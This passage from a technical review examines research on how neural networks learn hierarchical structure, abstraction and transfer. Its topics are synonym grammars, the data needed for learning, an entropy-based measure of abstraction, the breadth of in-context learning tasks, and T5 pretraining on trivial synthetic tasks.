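| yy | 2 | 2 |
| zx | 2 | 2 |

Synonyms have identical rows, so a learner that treats pairs as equivalent when their counts match has recovered A, B and C without being told that they exist.

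With a finite sample, the counts are noisy, and the learner needs enough data for the real differences to stand out. Let *n* be the number of classes, *m* the number of synonyms, *v* the number of different symbols at each level, *L* the number of levels and *P* the number of training strings. If every group has two members, as in the example, the typical sizes of the differences and of the noise are

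differences ≈ √(*mv* / *m*ᴸ), noise ≈ √(*nmv* / *P*).

The two are equal when

*P** ≈ *n* × *m*ᴸ.

The toy grammar is too small for the formula, which is meant for large *m*. With eight classes, eight synonyms, eight symbols and three levels, the differences are about 0.35. A sample of 1,000 strings has noise of about 0.72, which hides them. At 8 × 8³ = 4,096 strings, the noise falls to about the same size as the differences. The grammar can produce 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, strings, so the learner needs only one in 4,096 of them. Adding a fourth level multiplies the number of possible strings by nearly 17 million but the data needed by only eight.

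Deep convolutional networks, trained in the usual way, needed about as many examples as the formula gives. At that number of examples, their second layer also stopped responding to synonym swaps in the input, which is direct evidence that they had learned the groups. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible strings, so they did not benefit from the structure. Deep networks also did badly when the researchers trained them in a way that hardly changes their internal features.

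The most informative test removed the useful counts but kept the hierarchy. Suppose class 1 becomes A B or B A, and class 2 becomes A A or B B. A and B are then equally common in both positions of both classes, so counting single features cannot distinguish the classes. On such grammars, deep networks often did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Gradient training finds hidden structure if that structure shows up in simple statistics. This also casts doubt on the contrast between learning statistics and learning rules, because in this model the network learns the rules through the statistics.

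In this model, doubling the number of synonyms in a grammar with three levels multiplies the data needed by eight. The model also covers only one fixed grammar with labelled classes, whereas pretraining data comes from many sources and is mostly unlabelled. For mixtures of tasks, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a benefit of variety that partly offsets the need for more data. In its mathematical analysis, and in tests with transformers such as GPT-2, a network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their distinct parts much faster.

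### Is what the network learns abstract?

A layer whose output stays the same when synonyms are swapped is abstract in the ordinary sense, since it represents different surface forms alike. Researchers can check this only where they wrote the grammar and know the synonyms. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (*Absolute abstraction*, 2024) propose a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. They argue that depth alone is not enough for abstraction and that broad training data is crucial.

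Their measure looks at a layer whose units are either on (1) or off (0). It records how often each pattern of ones and zeros occurs when the network processes its data, and compares these frequencies with those of an ideal called the Hierarchical Feature Model. In the ideal, the units run from the coarsest feature to the finest, and the probability of a pattern *s* is

*h*(*s*) = e^(−*g* *m*(*s*)) / *Z*,

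where *m*(*s*) is the position of the finest feature that is on, *g* sets how quickly detailed patterns become rare, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three units and *g* = log 2, the probabilities are:

| Patterns | Finest feature on | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0.40 |
| 100 | first | 0.20 |
| 010, 110 | second | 0.10 |
| 001, 011, 101, 111 | third | 0.05 |

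The choice of this ideal comes from a thought experiment about widening the data. Imagine a catalogue of the animals of one continent that has to cover a second continent without getting longer. It needs a new coarse distinction, and to make room it has to drop the finest one. Orientale Caputo and colleagues write this as three operations on the probabilities:

- add a new coarse feature that is on half the time, whatever the other features are
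- shift some probability to the pattern with no features, so that an average description stays the same length
- remove the finest feature

The paper proves that repeating these steps leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. This is the distribution you get by keeping only the coarsest features of a Hierarchical Feature Model with infinitely many features. The paper calls it absolutely abstract because it doesn't depend on the original data.

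The distance from the ideal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*s*) log₂(*p*(*s*) / *h*(*s*)),

where *p*(*s*) is the frequency of pattern *s* in the network. It is zero if the frequencies match exactly. A layer of three units that used all eight patterns equally often would be 0.45 bits from the ideal in the table.

The researchers first tested deep belief networks, an older design that learns to generate images like those in its training data. They began with handwritten twos and added the other digits, letters, pictures of clothing and, in some runs, photographs. The distance generally fell when depth and breadth increased together. In a layer at a fixed depth, it fell at first and then rose as the data became broader. The researchers also trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code, here 12 units, and then reconstruct the image from it. In these networks,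 the distance fell with more layers and with broader data. In the autoencoder with six hidden layers, trained on the broadest data, the ten most common patterns were the ten that the theory predicts.

These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence of abstraction in the usual sense, because the measure doesn't take into account what the patterns stand for. If someone shuffled an autoencoder's codes, so that a shoe received the code of a seven and a seven that of the letter *k*, each pattern would occur as often as before and the distance would not change. Yet images with similar codes would no longer have anything in common. A small distance therefore can't establish that a network has learned abstractions, though it may accompany them. The paper also doesn't test whether networks closer to the ideal do better on new tasks.

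The tests also don't isolate breadth very well. Adding letters and clothing to the digits more than quadruples the number of images. The best-controlled step is from twos to all ten digits in the belief networks. Both sets contain 60,000 images, because the researchers made extra twos by shifting and rotating the originals. But the network for all ten digits started from the weights learned on the twos, so it had also trained for longer. Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had limited capacity and that their data covered a narrow range.

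### Does the structure carry over to new tasks?

The "new" tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer on tasks from a region that the training data left out. They used the same kind of problem with lists of ten numbers, scaled so that every task is a point on a sphere. They trained the transformer only on tasks within some angle of one point, the pole, and tested it on tasks all the way to the opposite side.

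Breadth here means the size of the angle, not the number of tasks. When the training region extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformer did well inside it and worse outside. When the region extended further, the transformer did about equally well on all tasks, including those nearly opposite the pole. A learner that made optimal use of its training distribution could not do this, because it would always settle on a task inside the region. With only a few examples, the networks trained on narrower regions beat the standard general method on tasks inside their region.

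In ten dimensions, about 94% of the sphere lies within 120° of the pole, so the successful networks had to extrapolate to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, 75% lies within that angle, yet the switch to the general solution still came at about 120°. The angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered, but in both cases the training data had to be very broad before the general solution appeared. With noisy answers, the switch came at about 135°.

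Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of angle and number of tasks. With few tasks, a network memorized them and solved no new ones. With many tasks from a small region, it solved new tasks only within that region. It needed both many tasks and a wide region to solve tasks everywhere. Changing the network's depth from two layers to ten did not change the 120° threshold.

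Every task here is a linear rule, so these results show transfer within one family of tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the kind of rule changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. In the right-angle case, for example, the training tasks might never give any weight to the tenth number, so nothing in training would teach the network that it could matter. The orbit transformer's failure to recover Newton's law fits the same pattern, because its data contained only one kind of motion.

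Broad training can help a network perform tasks it has not seen, but only if they differ from its training tasks in ways that those tasks already differed from one another. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* also reports success on tasks that had zero probability in training, given enough diversity. It is usually impossible to tell whether a language model's new tasks differ from its training tasks only in these ways.

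### Pretraining on almost nothing

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, found that pretraining on even a single trivial task can be useful, which suggests that the benefit of pretraining doesn't come only from broad data. They pretrained T5-Small, a transformer with 60 million weights, on a million artificial examples and then fine-tuned it on six practical tasks. In the Identity task, the network only had to copy a string of random symbols. In the Set task, it had to leave out repeats, so that "a a c b a b" became "a c b".

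They measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining each version achieved:

benefit = (score − score from random weights) / (score of ordinary T5 − score from random weights).

The table shows scores for three of the six tasks and the average benefit over all six:

| Pretraining | Summaries | Reading questions | Code translation | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.9 | 17.2 | 57.0 | 0% |
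| Identity | 30.2 | 26.1 | 57.8 | 46% |
| Nested brackets | 27.1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 49% |
| Set | 32.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 65% |
| LIME | 33.2 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 67% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 34.0 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 77% |
| Ordinary T5 | 35.8 | 77.5 | 61.6 | 100% |

The nested brackets form a simple formal language. Earlier researchers chose it because distant words in a sentence also depend on each other, as matching brackets do. Across the six tasks, this language was hardly better than copying. LIME consists of three tasks based on substituting symbols into a rule.

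The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. Set achieved 82% of the benefit for summaries but 52% for reading questions, and Identity achieved only 15% for reading questions. Code translation counts as much as the other tasks in the average, although ordinary pretraining improved it by less than five points.

A network pretrained on trivial tasks, such as copying symbols and leaving out repeats, gained a great deal on English tasks even though its pretraining included no English. One explanation is that the trivial tasks teach abstract operations. Copying works for any symbol, and leaving out repeats requires detecting when two symbols are the same. Practising a single rule on thousands of different symbols might therefore supply much of the ability that people credit to broad data.

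The next experiment suggests that part of the gain comes from the average and spread of the starting weights. Wu and colleagues recorded only these two values for each block of weights in the network pretrained on Set, then filled a new network with random numbers that had the same averages and spreads. This removed whatever the original had learned about repeats, but the new network still had 39% of the benefit. Lowering the starting value of one kind of scaling weight throughout an otherwise random network produced 21% of the benefit.

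Better-scaled starting weights are therefore enough to produce more than half of Set's benefit, without any learned rule. This supports the objection that pretrained networks may outperform randomly initialized ones, for instance on artificial grammars, partly because their weights are easier to train. A fairer baseline would initialize the random network with weights that have the same means and spreads as the pretrained network's.

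Ten thousand steps of pretraining on real text from Wikipedia still beat the same number of steps on Set for five of the six tasks, including code translation and a chemistry task that involve no ordinary prose. On the sixth, Wikipedia came within 0.1 points of Set. The architecture and number of steps were the same, so the difference must come from the training data and the training task built on them. But Wikipedia differs from the Set task in vocabulary, word order and subject matter as well as breadth, and the scores measure how useful the pretraining is after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, not whether the model can infer a new rule.

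### From artificial tasks to language models

In the regression experiments, researchers can separate breadth from quantity because they can count the tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are, so nobody can say whether a given language model is above or below a threshold like theirs.

Model size also makes it harder to tell whether broad data causes the ability. In the regression experiments, larger networks memorized more readily, while in An and colleagues' experiment with artificial grammars, larger pretrained models transferred better to new symbols. Both results make sense if ordinary text is too varied for even a large model to memorize most of it, since extra capacity would then go towards learning finer structure. But the larger models may just have learned English grammar more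 thoroughly. Testing these explanations would require pretraining models of several sizes on equal amounts of narrow and broad text, then testing them on rules that neither kind of text contains.
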